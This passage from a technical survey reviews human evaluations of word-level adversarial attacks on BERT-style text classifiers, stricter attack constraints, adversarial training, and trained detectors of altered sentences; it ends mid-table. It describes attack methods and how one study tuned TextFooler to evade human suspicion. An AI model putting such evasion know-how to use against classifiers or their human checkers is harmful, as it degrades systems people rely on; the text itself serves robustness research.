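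How people label the originals also matters. To check CLARE, Li, Zhang and colleagues showed crowd workers 300 AG News items that both CLARE and TextFooler had altered successfully. The workers gave the official topic to 68 percent of CLARE's versions, 70 percent of TextFooler's and only 71 percent of the originals. Almost all of the disagreement with the official topics was therefore there before the attacks, because topics such as business and technology overlap.

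Human judges' accuracy on altered texts is hard to interpret without their accuracy on the originals. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) reports that judges' accuracy on altered texts was 94 percent for IMDB and 91 percent for MNLI, but gives no figures for the originals.

The workers in the CLARE study also compared the two attacks. On meaning, they preferred CLARE's sentences in 56 percent of responses and TextFooler's in 16 percent, and were neutral in the rest. This is good evidence that CLARE beats TextFooler on news items, but not that CLARE's sentences are good, because the workers could have been choosing the better of two bad sentences.

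To test whether BAE's altered texts seemed natural, Garg and Ramakrishnan had three annotators read 50 genuine texts to get a feel for the data, then rate others from 1 (surely adversarial) to 5 (surely original). On one dataset, the originals averaged 4.26, BAE's word replacements 3.91 and TextFooler's texts 3.17. The annotators also chose the correct sentiment for 90 to 96 percent of the originals across three datasets, compared with 84 to 85 percent for BAE's replacements and 79 to 83 percent for TextFooler's texts. Garg and Ramakrishnan acknowledged that the gap between original and altered texts showed the limits of the attacks.

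Li, Ma and colleagues had three annotators judge 100 original texts and 100 texts altered by BERT-Attack for each task. The annotators labelled 85 percent of the altered IMDB reviews correctly, but only 70 percent of the altered MNLI pairs.

Later attacks came with similar checks. For *DA^3* (2023), three judges read 50 pairs of texts from each dataset. The check in *SSCAE* (2024) compared four attacks, and the new one came out best, with human accuracy on its altered Yelp reviews 6.5 percent lower than on the originals. These results can't be combined into a ranking, because each attack's inventors choose the texts, the rival attacks and the questions, and the questions differ slightly between checks.

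### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much larger test of attacks designed by others. They used the TextAttack library to run nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with models trained on Rotten Tomatoes, IMDB and Yelp reviews. The attacks produced 25,283 successful adversarial examples, from which they drew texts of at most 50 words.

The nine attacks were TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, BERT-Attack, CLARE, FGA, IGA, PSO and Kuleshov. FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, and IGA and PSO also use evolutionary searches. Kuleshov, named after its first author, replaces words one at a time.

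The 378 participants were adults. The researchers recruited 178 through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and 200 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the 378, 136 were native or bilingual English speakers, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited working proficiency.

In the first part of the questionnaire, each participant read five altered and five original reviews, one at a time and in mixed order. No one saw two versions of the same review. Participants labeled each review positive or negative, said whether it was grammatical, and rated the clarity of its meaning from 1 to 4. They then chose between "written by a human" and "computer-altered". If they chose "computer-altered", they marked the words they thought a program had changed.

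In the second part, participants saw four new altered texts, learned how many words the attack had changed in each, and had to pick exactly that many. In the third part, they saw the same four texts beside the originals and judged whether the attack had added grammar errors and how well it had preserved the meaning.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Changed words found, number not given | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
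|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 35.1% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 46.7% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 30.3% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 50.3% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 47.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 45.0% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 57.6% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
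| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 53.2% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 45.3% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | 3.44 | – |

### How much harm did the attacks do to the label?

Readers disagreed with the original label of 28.1 percent of the altered texts, and Dyrmishi and colleagues take this as the share whose meaning the attacks changed. But readers also disagreed with the label of 11.2 percent of the unaltered texts, because some reviews are ambiguous and some readers are careless. The attacks therefore account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

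Even this difference doesn't show how many texts the attacks spoiled. There were only two labels, so a reader who couldn't understand a text would still pick the original one about half the time. To produce the drop, the attacks would have to spoil about 22 percent of the texts if every spoiled text clearly expressed the opposite opinion, or about 44 percent if the spoiled texts were so confusing that readers guessed.

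Scores also varied widely between attacks. TextFooler's texts scored only three points below the originals, and FGA, IGA and Kuleshov were similarly close. The differences for these four attacks were not statistically significant. BAE and CLARE scored 33 points below the originals, so readers agreed with the original label little more often than by chance.

This is unsurprising, since the language models behind BAE and CLARE can suggest words with the opposite meaning. CLARE's texts were the second clearest of the nine attacks but tied with BAE's for the worst preservation of meaning, so many of them were probably readable sentences whose meaning had changed. PWWS's texts had the lowest clarity score, so they may have confused readers more often.

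For TextFooler, the larger study broadly supports what Jin and colleagues found about labels on movie reviews, but not the stronger claim about meaning. Readers gave TextFooler's texts 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the original meaning, where 2 stood for "somehow" and 3 for "almost".

BAE did far worse than in its inventors' check, where annotators had chosen the right sentiment for about 85 percent of its word replacements. A difference in software may be part of the reason. For sentiment tasks, Garg and Ramakrishnan also used synonym vectors to remove antonyms, according to their appendix. The TextAttack version that Dyrmishi and colleagues used seems to lack this step. If so, the poor result fairly represents the version most researchers run but underrates the attack described in the paper.

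The CLARE paper found that altering sentences almost never changed the labels human readers gave them, but those readers were labeling news topics, which a single changed word is less likely to affect.

### What makes a text look altered?

Readers suspected computer involvement in 60.3 percent of the altered texts and 21.4 percent of the originals. Texts altered by FGA, the least suspicious attack, still aroused suspicion 46.5 percent of the time.

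To be useful against a system that people check, an altered text must usually keep its label and escape suspicion. Dyrmishi and colleagues don't say how often both happened at once, but the two percentages imply that between 12 and 40 percent of the judgements on altered texts met both conditions, compared with between 67 and 79 percent for the originals. Genuine reviews would therefore fail this test fairly often, though much less often than altered ones.

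Readers found it easier to suspect that a text had been altered than to identify the changed words. When they suspected an altered text but didn't know how many words had changed, they marked 45.3 percent of the changed words. In the second part of the questionnaire, where they knew the number, they found 52.4 percent. They would have found about 23 percent by picking words at random, because the attacks had changed roughly that share of the words in those texts.

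Readers were more likely to suspect altered texts that they found less clear. They suspected 86.8 percent of those they rated "not clear", 75.7 percent of the "barely clear", 56.7 percent of the "almost clear", and 25.5 percent of the "very clear", which is not far above the 21.4 percent for original texts. However, the same person gave both answers about a text, so a reader who had already noticed something odd may have rated it less clear as a result.

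Readers' command of English mattered less than one might expect. Readers with professional proficiency suspected 64.6 percent of the altered texts, native speakers 57.0 percent and those with limited proficiency 54.8 percent. All three groups were about equally likely to give the original label. Native speakers were the most likely to say that an attack had added grammar errors.

The number of changed words also affected suspicion. Texts with a larger share of changed words looked less natural, were less clear and kept less of their original meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between that share and whether readers gave the original label, presumably because one badly chosen word is enough to reverse an opinion.

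This affects the headline figure because the researchers deliberately chose texts with many different amounts of change, up to 40 percent of the words. According to the appendix, 63 percent of the judgements in the first part concerned texts with more than a fifth of their words changed. For TextFooler, the share was 78 percent, although it changes about 17 percent of the words on average on MR. A random sample of successful attacks would probably have aroused less suspicion. The selection also favours FGA and IGA in the comparison between attacks, because neither can change more than 20 percent of the words.

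### Does bad grammar arouse suspicion?

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers found grammar errors more often in texts they thought a human had written than in texts they thought a computer had altered. They conclude that grammar is not a relevant criterion for naturalness. This surprising conclusion is probably due to a mix-up over what "Yes" meant.

In the paper, readers suspected 44.6 percent of the altered texts when they answered "Yes" to a question about grammar, 73.0 percent when they answered "No" and 63.6 percent when they answered "Not sure". The researchers treat "Yes" as meaning that the text contained errors. But the questionnaire printed in the paper asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "Yes" means that the grammar was fine. As one would expect, then, readers suspected the texts they found ungrammatical more often than those they found grammatical.

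Other results support the same conclusion. In the third part of the questionnaire, readers judged whether the attack had *introduced* errors, so "Yes" clearly meant bad grammar. They answered "Yes" for 55.4 percent of BERT-Attack's texts, the highest share, and 16.4 percent of CLARE's, the lowest. The disputed figures from the first part show the reverse, with the most "errors" for CLARE and the fewest for BERT-Attack. Across the nine attacks, the two sets of figures have a correlation of about −0.9, which would be very strange if both measured bad grammar.

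Dyrmishi and colleagues were also surprised that readers reported fewer errors in texts with more changed words, while LanguageTool found more. If "Yes" meant "grammatical", readers would have reported more errors in those texts, consistent with LanguageTool. This reading would also resolve the apparent conflict over CLARE, whose grammar LanguageTool had rated best and readers had seemed to rate worst. CLARE's grammar would then be better than BERT-Attack's by both measures.

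The question about "Yes" doesn't affect the finding that readers noticed many errors LanguageTool missed, because that comparison used the third part of the questionnaire. Anyone can settle the question from the participants' answers, which Dyrmishi (2023) published online as *ACL_2023_Human_Study_Adversarial_Text.7z*.

### Suspicion on a five-point scale

A forced choice between "human" and "computer-altered" doesn't distinguish slight doubt from complete certainty, so Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) used a five-point scale in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*. Raters gave a text 1 if they were very confident that a human had written it with no computer alteration, 2 if they thought this was probably so, 3 if they were uncertain, 4 if they thought a computer had probably altered it, and 5 if they were very confident that a computer had altered it.

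The study used 603 sentences from MR and four altered versions of each, made to fool BERT with TextFooler, BAE, the genetic attack and a misspelling attack by Pruthi and colleagues. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated the sentences, and no worker saw two versions of the same sentence. Most sentences received one rating, but 315 received three. The paper gives a total of 3,715 ratings, while its table of scores adds up to 3,015, the number of original and altered sentences combined.

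| Text | Mean score | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% | 61% |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 | 21% | 66% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 65% |
| Misspellings | 2.55 | 30% | 76% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 75% |
| All altered texts | 2.42 | 27% | 71% |

The altered texts had a higher average score than the originals, but still on the human side of the scale. Tonni and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the originals and the texts altered by TextFooler or the genetic attack, though both comparisons came close to the usual threshold.

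Readers in Tonni and colleagues' study found BAE's sentences the most suspicious, whereas both BAE's inventors and Dyrmishi and colleagues had found them less suspicious than TextFooler's. Tonni and colleagues don't know why the results differ. Dyrmishi and colleagues used heavily altered TextFooler texts, which may explain part of the difference, but BAE's inventors hadn't selected texts for heavy alteration.

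The raters often disagreed. Tonni and colleagues measured how far the three scores for a sentence lay, on average, from the middle one:

δ = (|k₁ − m| + |k₂ − m| + |k₃ − m|) / 3,

where k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the scores and m is their median. Three identical scores give 0, and the largest possible value is 1.33. The average was 0.61. With three raters, this is simply a third of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so the gap averaged 1.8 points. All three raters agreed on only 43 of the 315 sentences.

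If the raters had assigned scores at random, using each score as often as they actually did, the average gap would have been about 2.1 points, by a rough calculation from the published totals. Their actual agreement was only a little better. Careless crowd workers don't seem to be the whole explanation, because three native English speakers whom the researchers knew disagreed slightly more (0.65) on a smaller sample of 75 sentences.

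Perhaps the altered sentences are hard to spot because film critics like unusual phrases, which makes an odd phrase weak evidence that a computer altered the sentence. In one genuine sentence from this dataset, a critic writes that a film will leave most viewers "yawning with admiration". When Tonni and colleagues had GPT-4 rate suspicion on the same scale, it gave that sentence a 4.

Raters may also be influenced by how many altered texts they expect. The main survey didn't tell raters that four fifths of the sentences were altered. In a second survey of 750 sentences, Tonni and colleagues told raters that most of the texts were altered. The average score of the altered texts rose from 2.42 to 2.64, and that of the originals rose from 2.05 to 2.42. The attacks ranked in roughly the same order as before. The warning made raters more suspicious of both kinds of text but no better at telling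 them apart, since the gap between the averages shrank from 0.37 to 0.22.

Automatic measures barely predicted these ratings. BERTScore had a correlation of −0.09 with suspicion, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. BLEURT, the strongest of the eleven measures, reached −0.14. Such measures compare the altered text with its original, which the raters never saw. Noise in the ratings would also have kept the correlations low for any measure.

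### Why the two studies disagree

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers suspected 60 percent of altered texts. Tonni and colleagues found 27 percent, if we count scores of 4 and 5 on their scale as suspicion. The gap is probably due to how the studies asked the question. A reader with a mild doubt could choose 2 or 3 on Tonni's scale, but had to choose one of two answers in Dyrmishi's study.

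Tonni and colleagues considered a stricter rule that counts every score except 1 as suspicion. This raises the share counted as suspicious to 71 percent for altered texts, or 69 percent for all texts including the originals, and they say the result is closer to the earlier study's 60 percent. But the rule also counts a rating of "probably written by a human" as suspicion. It marks 61 percent of the genuine sentences as suspicious, compared with 21 percent in the earlier study.

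| Study and rule | Altered texts suspected | Genuine texts suspected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, forced choice | 60% | 21% | 39 points |
| Tonni and colleagues, scores of 4 or 5 | 27% | 17% | 10 points |
| Tonni and colleagues, scores of 2 to 5 | 71% | 61% | 10 points |

Moving the cut-off raises or lowers both columns together. It can make the first column match, but it leaves the difference at about 10 points. A comparison that needs no cut-off gives the same impression. It measures how often a randomly chosen altered text has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50 percent. The published figures work out at about 69 percent for the earlier study and 58 percent for the later one. The higher figure is close to the 69.2 percent that Morris and colleagues reported for judges who sorted real from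 TextFooler-altered reviews.

So readers in the earlier study were better at telling altered texts from genuine ones, and the wording of the answers can't fully explain the difference between the studies. The choice of attacks isn't the main reason either, because the difference remains for TextFooler alone. Readers suspected 61.5 percent of its texts in the earlier study, while in the later one 21 percent of its texts received a 4 or 5, barely more than the share of originals that did.

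How the texts were selected probably matters a great deal. Dyrmishi and colleagues included many heavily altered texts, and their readers became more suspicious as the changes increased in number. Tonni and colleagues did not sort texts by the amount of change, so their TextFooler sentences were presumably closer to what the attack usually produces.

The tasks also required different amounts of attention. Dyrmishi's participants judged only ten texts in the first part, and had to consider the sentiment, grammar and clarity of each before deciding who had written it. These questions may have helped them notice faults. Tonni's raters gave a single score to each sentence in batches of 53. They passed attention checks, but someone rating their fortieth sentence may not examine every word. Neither study tested these explanations by changing one condition at a time.

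The later study is probably the better guide to lightly altered reviews that people read quickly, and the earlier study to heavily altered reviews that people examine closely. Neither establishes a fixed rate at which people detect adversarial examples, and both used only short English reviews. People might overlook a few odd words more easily in a long text, but a long text also has more places where an attack could leave them.

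### Using readers' suspicion to improve an attack

Tonni and colleagues also trained a program to predict the ratings, so that an attack could avoid suspicious sentences. The best version averaged the predictions of a BERT model that took the sentence as input and a second model that used 322 numerical features. These features included word vectors, grammar scores, signals from detectors of adversarial text and GPT-4's suspicion score.

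On the 315 sentences with three ratings, the predictions correlated at 0.515 with the median human score, accounting for about a quarter of the variation. The predictor worked better on original sentences (0.50) than on those altered by TextFooler (0.37) or BAE (0.15). Disagreement among raters probably limits how well any such program could do.

The researchers then added the predictor to TextFooler as another check, rejecting any candidate sentence with a predicted score above 2.5. They compared the attacks with and without this check on 23 sentences for which the ordinary attack had produced something especially suspicious and the modified attack had found an alternative. Five people chose the version in each pair that seemed written by a human. The majority chose the modified attack's version in 18 of the 23 pairs.

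In one example, the original review described "the skirmishes for power waged among victims and predators" and their "artificial suspense". TextFooler changed these phrases to "the intermingled for power waged among victims and predators" and "synthetic awaited". With the new check, it produced "the struggles for power realized with victims and predators" and "synthetic suspense", and all five people preferred this version.

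When other raters scored the sentences one at a time, the average score fell from 2.61 to 2.26, about the same as for TextFooler's sentences in general. The check therefore brought some of the worst sentences up to the attack's usual standard. The raters judged only whether the sentences looked human, so the experiment doesn't show whether the less suspicious versions kept the original meaning any better.

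## How far does success fall when the checks are set to match human judgement?

Stricter checks should lower TextFooler's success rate if many of its successes changed the text's meaning. To measure the drop, Morris and colleagues asked people how similar two texts had to be before the meaning counted as unchanged, reset TextFooler's checks to match, and ran it against BERT again. Its success rate fell from at least 85 percent to less than 15 percent on each of five datasets.

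### Ratings of the original attacks

Morris and colleagues began with two existing attacks, TextFooler against BERT and the genetic attack against an LSTM. For each attack and dataset, they drew 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings of each from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers set an average of 4 as the minimum for an acceptable example.

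TextFooler received an average rating of 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Jin and colleagues had reported much better ratings for TextFooler, probably because they asked judges a different question. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. Hauser and colleagues add that judges comparing two long documents may not bother with the few words that differ.

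In a separate test, workers saw single movie-review sentences and judged whether each was real or computer-altered. They marked 57 percent of TextFooler's sentences and 19 percent of the originals as altered. Overall, they were right 69.2 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

### Building a stricter TextFooler

Morris and colleagues showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They compared the answers with the cosine similarity of the words' counter-fitted vectors and chose a minimum similarity of 0.9. They give TextFooler's original minimum as 0.5, although it is 0.7 in the TextFooler paper.

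The researchers fixed the minimum word similarity at 0.9, generated altered texts at five minimums for sentence similarity from 0.95 to 0.99, and had people rate 100 texts at each level. At 0.98, the judges on average agreed that the meaning was the same. This number can't be compared directly with TextFooler's original sentence minimum, because the researchers also switched the encoder to a BERT model trained further on human similarity ratings.

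Finally, they added LanguageTool to reject changes that introduced grammar errors. The new attack, TFAdjusted, searches for changes in the same way as TextFooler, so only the checks differ.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
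| Meaning preserved (1–5), TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Texts with added grammar errors, TextFooler | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% | 26.7% | 20.1% |
| Texts with added grammar errors, TFAdjusted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judges' accuracy at spotting altered texts, TextFooler | – | – | 69.2% | – | – |
| Judges' accuracy at spotting altered texts, TFAdjusted | – | – | 58.8% | – | – |

The meaning ratings rose to about 4 on all three datasets that people judged, and judges found the altered sentences harder to spot. The zero counts for grammar errors are less impressive, because LanguageTool did both the filtering and the counting, and it misses many wrong verb forms.

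Success on MR falls from 86.6 percent with TextFooler to 10.6 percent with TFAdjusted. TFAdjusted applies its checks during the search, so it can try other words when one isn't allowed. Its success rate is the share of sentences for which this particular search found an allowed change that fooled BERT. The fall therefore doesn't mean that people rejected seven out of eight of TextFooler's successes.

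In ten randomly chosen attempts on MR, TextFooler succeeded nine times and TFAdjusted once. In the attempt where TFAdjusted succeeded, the original review said the film had "some clever bits". TextFooler changed "bits" to "smithereens", and TFAdjusted changed it to "traits". Most of the examples that TFAdjusted lost were poor ones. In one, TextFooler had changed a story "powerful enough" to grip the audience to one "pompous enough" to do so. But another lost example changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would probably accept, and TFAdjusted found nothing to replace it.

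### Which check does the work?

Morris and colleagues then removed one check at a time from TFAdjusted and measured its success rate again.

| Check removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

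The word-vector check lowers success the most, while the grammar check makes almost no difference. Without the word-vector check, success on MR returns to 52.9 percent, and on IMDB it is slightly higher than TextFooler's original rate, even though the minimum sentence similarity is still 0.98. IMDB reviews are long, and changing one word in a long text barely changes the sentence vector.

Nobody rated the sentences that these weakened versions produced, so the experiment shows which check stops the attack, but not how many of the blocked changes were bad.

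Hauser and colleagues found the same pattern with attacks that don't normally check word vectors. They required a word similarity of at least 0.5, which is mild by comparison. On Yelp, this cut success rates from 92.2 to 33.3 percent for PWWS, from 93.5 to 49.5 percent for BERT-Attack, and from 31.5 to 0.4 percent for BAE. Few of the words BAE gets from BERT are also close neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors.

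### Does the strict threshold discard good synonyms?

Thresholds set this way almost certainly discard some acceptable changes. Morris and colleagues set them where the average rating reached "agree", but an average can be low while some of the individual changes are fine. Hauser and colleagues criticise the thresholds for this reason, as their own judges accepted a number of replacements that scored lower. Chiang and Lee showed that a high minimum for word similarity also favours changes such as "film" to "films" over real synonyms.

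The words people choose are further evidence, though hard to interpret. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) studied the replacements crowd workers made when trying to fool RoBERTa on IMDB reviews. They kept only texts whose sentiment other workers judged unchanged. The old and new words had an average similarity of 0.53 in the counter-fitted vectors, far below the 0.9 threshold. However, the same calculation gives TextFooler's replacements an average of 0.43, below the attack's own minimum of 0.5, so these averages may not be on the same scale as the threshold.

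How much this matters depends on what counts as a valid adversarial example. A check that required only the label to stay the same, not the meaning, could allow many more changes.

A better encoder might also make such strict thresholds unnecessary. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, attribute the usual encoders' trouble with opposites to training mostly on unlabelled text. They built a new encoder by averaging the sentence vectors of seven small classifiers trained on labelled data. Labelled data can help with opposites because a classifier that sorts reviews, for example, has to separate "good" from "bad".

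Herel and colleagues used each encoder in both TextFooler and TFAdjusted to attack RoBERTa models, and five annotators rated whether the altered texts kept their meaning. Up to 70 percent of the apparent successes failed this test. The share of attacks that both fooled the model and passed the test was 1.2 to 5.1 times as high with the new encoder as with the older ones. Two of the seven classifiers were trained on movie and Yelp reviews, which were also in the test data, so the advantage may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

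*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) is more favourable to the older encoders. It calls an altered text that fools the similarity check a second-order adversarial example. In one, "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down", yet the Universal Sentence Encoder gave the pair a similarity of 0.93. The victim model had to compare the sentence with one about two bearded men sitting side by side, and it correctly changed its answer to "contradiction".

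To see how common such cases might be, Morris built an attack on the encoder. It replaced at least three words with antonyms and succeeded if the similarity score stayed above the minimum. At any given minimum, an ordinary synonym attack fooled the classifier more than twice as often as the antonym attack fooled the encoder. Morris concludes that most adversarial examples may be real errors by the classifier. But the test made the encoder harder to fool by requiring at least three antonyms, when a single one can reverse a review.

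### How many successful attacks are valid?

Hauser and colleagues judged individual replacements instead of whole texts. They ran four attacks against BERT on AG News and on Yelp reviews of up to 80 words. For each attack, they showed crowd workers 100 replacements, each in a short stretch of the surrounding text, and asked how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning of that text, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five workers rated each replacement.

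| Attack | Average rating (1–7) | Replacements rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

A score of 5 means "somewhat agree", so even TextFooler's replacements usually failed a fairly lenient test. When the workers saw only the two words, they rated PWWS about as highly as TextFooler. PWWS's rating fell from 3.83 to 2.70 when they saw the surrounding text, as one would expect of an attack that often picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word.

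Most attacks replace several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every replacement was. If p is the share of acceptable replacements and P(i) is the share of successful attacks that replace i words, then

share of valid attacks ≈ Σ P(i) · pⁱ.

With TextFooler's p of 0.24, an attack that replaces one word has a 24 percent chance of being valid. With two words the chance is about 6 percent, and with three it is about 1 percent. Averaged over the numbers of words the attacks replaced, the estimated chance is about 4 percent for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2 percent for BERT-Attack and about 1 percent for BAE. The claim that 96 to 99 percent of the attacks are invalid comes from these estimates.

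The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes even if each is acceptable alone. But the estimate could also be too low. If 24 percent of the texts contained only good replacements and the rest only bad ones, 24 percent of the attacks would be valid, however many words they changed. The true share of valid TextFooler attacks is presumably somewhere in between, so it could be several times the estimate and still be low.

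The estimate also uses the strict sense of validity, so it doesn't contradict Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding that readers gave the original label to 86 percent of the reviews altered by TextFooler.

### Milder thresholds

Hauser and colleagues considered minimums of 0.9 and 0.98 too strict, so they tried lower ones. They also fixed a loophole in BAE and the version of TextFooler they tested, which both compared each new text with the previous version instead of the original. The table shows the success rates on BERT with this fix.

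| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The second row uses TextFooler's usual minimums. With those thresholds unchanged, closing the loophole cut the attack's success rate from 85.0 to 25.0 percent on AG News and from 90.5 to 49.2 percent on Yelp.

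In both studies, most successful attacks change the meaning, and BERT resists careful synonym attacks much better than the headline success rates suggest. The studies disagree about how strict the checks should be. On Yelp, the success rate is 49 percent with one defensible set of minimums and 11 percent with another.

### Comparing search methods fairly

Loose checks can also make one attack's search method look better than another's. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack, but the two attacks differed in both their search and their checks. Morris and colleagues ran both searches on MR with the same checks. With TextFooler's checks, the genetic search succeeded 95.0 percent of the time and TextFooler's search 91.1 percent. With TFAdjusted's checks, the rates were 12.0 and 10.6 percent, a difference small enough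 to be due to chance.

TextFooler's apparent lead came from its looser checks, but it is still much faster than the genetic search. With the strict checks, it needed an average of 27 queries per sentence, compared with 4,432 for the genetic search.

The genetic search isn't the best choice either. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared more search methods under the same checks. Beam search, which keeps the best few altered texts at each step and builds on all of them, usually beat the genetic search with fewer queries. Particle swarm optimisation, which also evolves a population of texts, did slightly better than beam search but needed about six times as many queries.

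The choice of allowed replacement words affected success more than the choice of search method. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on the MR dataset with replacements from counter-fitted word vectors and a minimum word similarity of 0.9, every search method succeeded 17 to 22 percent of the time. When they took replacements from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into smaller units, and dropped the minimum word similarity, beam search succeeded 81 percent of the time.

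### Do better examples make better training data?

Developers can try to protect a model through adversarial training, which means adding adversarial examples to its training data with the labels of the original texts. If the examples are invalid, those labels are wrong and could harm the model.

Morris and colleagues attacked all 9,595 training sentences in MR. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. Jin and colleagues had reported that adversarial training helped, but results varied so much between training runs that a single lucky run could explain their finding.

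Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, had more success with adversarial training by generating new examples before each round. Their attack, which also uses strict checks, succeeded against an ordinary BERT on 42.9 percent of IMDB reviews and 20.9 percent of MR sentences. After adversarial training, it succeeded on 12.7 and 13.2 percent. The training protected less against TextFooler, whose success rate fell from 85.0 to 66.0 percent on IMDB and from 91.6 to 90.6 percent on MR.

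Hauser and colleagues suspected that many attacks work simply because they introduce words BERT has rarely seen. On AG News, the typical word that TextFooler replaced appeared 736 times in the training data, and the typical new word 18 times. So they trained BERT on extra copies of its training texts, with up to 40 percent of the words replaced by random neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors. This method needs no attack program and is much faster than adversarial training. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0 to 52.4 percent on AG News and from 90.5 to 29.8 percent on Yelp, and BERT's ordinary accuracy remained almost unchanged.

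They then added a second step. Before classifying a text, the system makes eight copies, randomly replaces 40 percent of the words in each (leaving out stop words), and combines BERT's answers. This undid most of the remaining attacks and brought TextFooler's success rate below 5 percent on both datasets. But TextFooler had prepared its examples against BERT alone. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would query the whole system, and they did not test the defence against such an attack.

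## What happens when a trained detector rejects unnatural sentences?

Most of the checks described so far apply a fixed rule, such as a minimum similarity or a ban on new grammar errors. Another option is to train a language model to recognise altered sentences, and let the attack use only sentences that the model accepts. Morris and colleagues suggested in 2020 that such a model could replace people in judging whether a sentence looks suspicious. *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples* presents one such detector, and *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense* presents a more general one. With these detectors in place, DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack lost most of their successes and TextFooler lost roughly half. Neither paper shows that the rejected sentences were the ones people would find unnatural.

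### How the detector works

The detector is a BERT classifier that chooses between two answers, original and altered. BERT turns a sentence into a series of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word and one for a marker in front of the sentence. The detector uses only the marker's vector, h₀, which serves as a summary of the whole sentence:

(p_original, p_altered) = softmax(W h₀ + b).

The detector learns W and b in training. The softmax function turns the two results computed with them into probabilities that add up to 1. The sentence's anomaly score is p_altered, the probability that it is adversarial.

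Training reduces the usual loss for a two-way classifier. If s is the anomaly score and t is 1 for an altered sentence and 0 for an original one, then

loss = −[t log s + (1 − t) log(1 − s)].

An altered sentence with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.3.

In the first paper, Wang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack and dataset, in two stages. They began by altering each training sentence once in the style of the attack, whether or not the change fooled the classifier. To imitate TextFooler, for example, they replaced some words with synonyms from WordNet. They then continued training with real adversarial examples, which the attack had made from the same training sentences.

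In use, the detector sees a single sentence and never the original behind it.

### How many altered sentences does it catch?

The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples these detectors each caught, and then the percentage of genuine texts each wrongly flagged. SCPN, the paraphrasing attack, can't handle texts as long as IMDB reviews.

| Attack | MR | SST-2 | IMDB | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
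| DeepWordBug | 96.2 / 1.3 | 98.5 / 3.7 | 94.4 / 1.6 | 97.6 / 9.2 |
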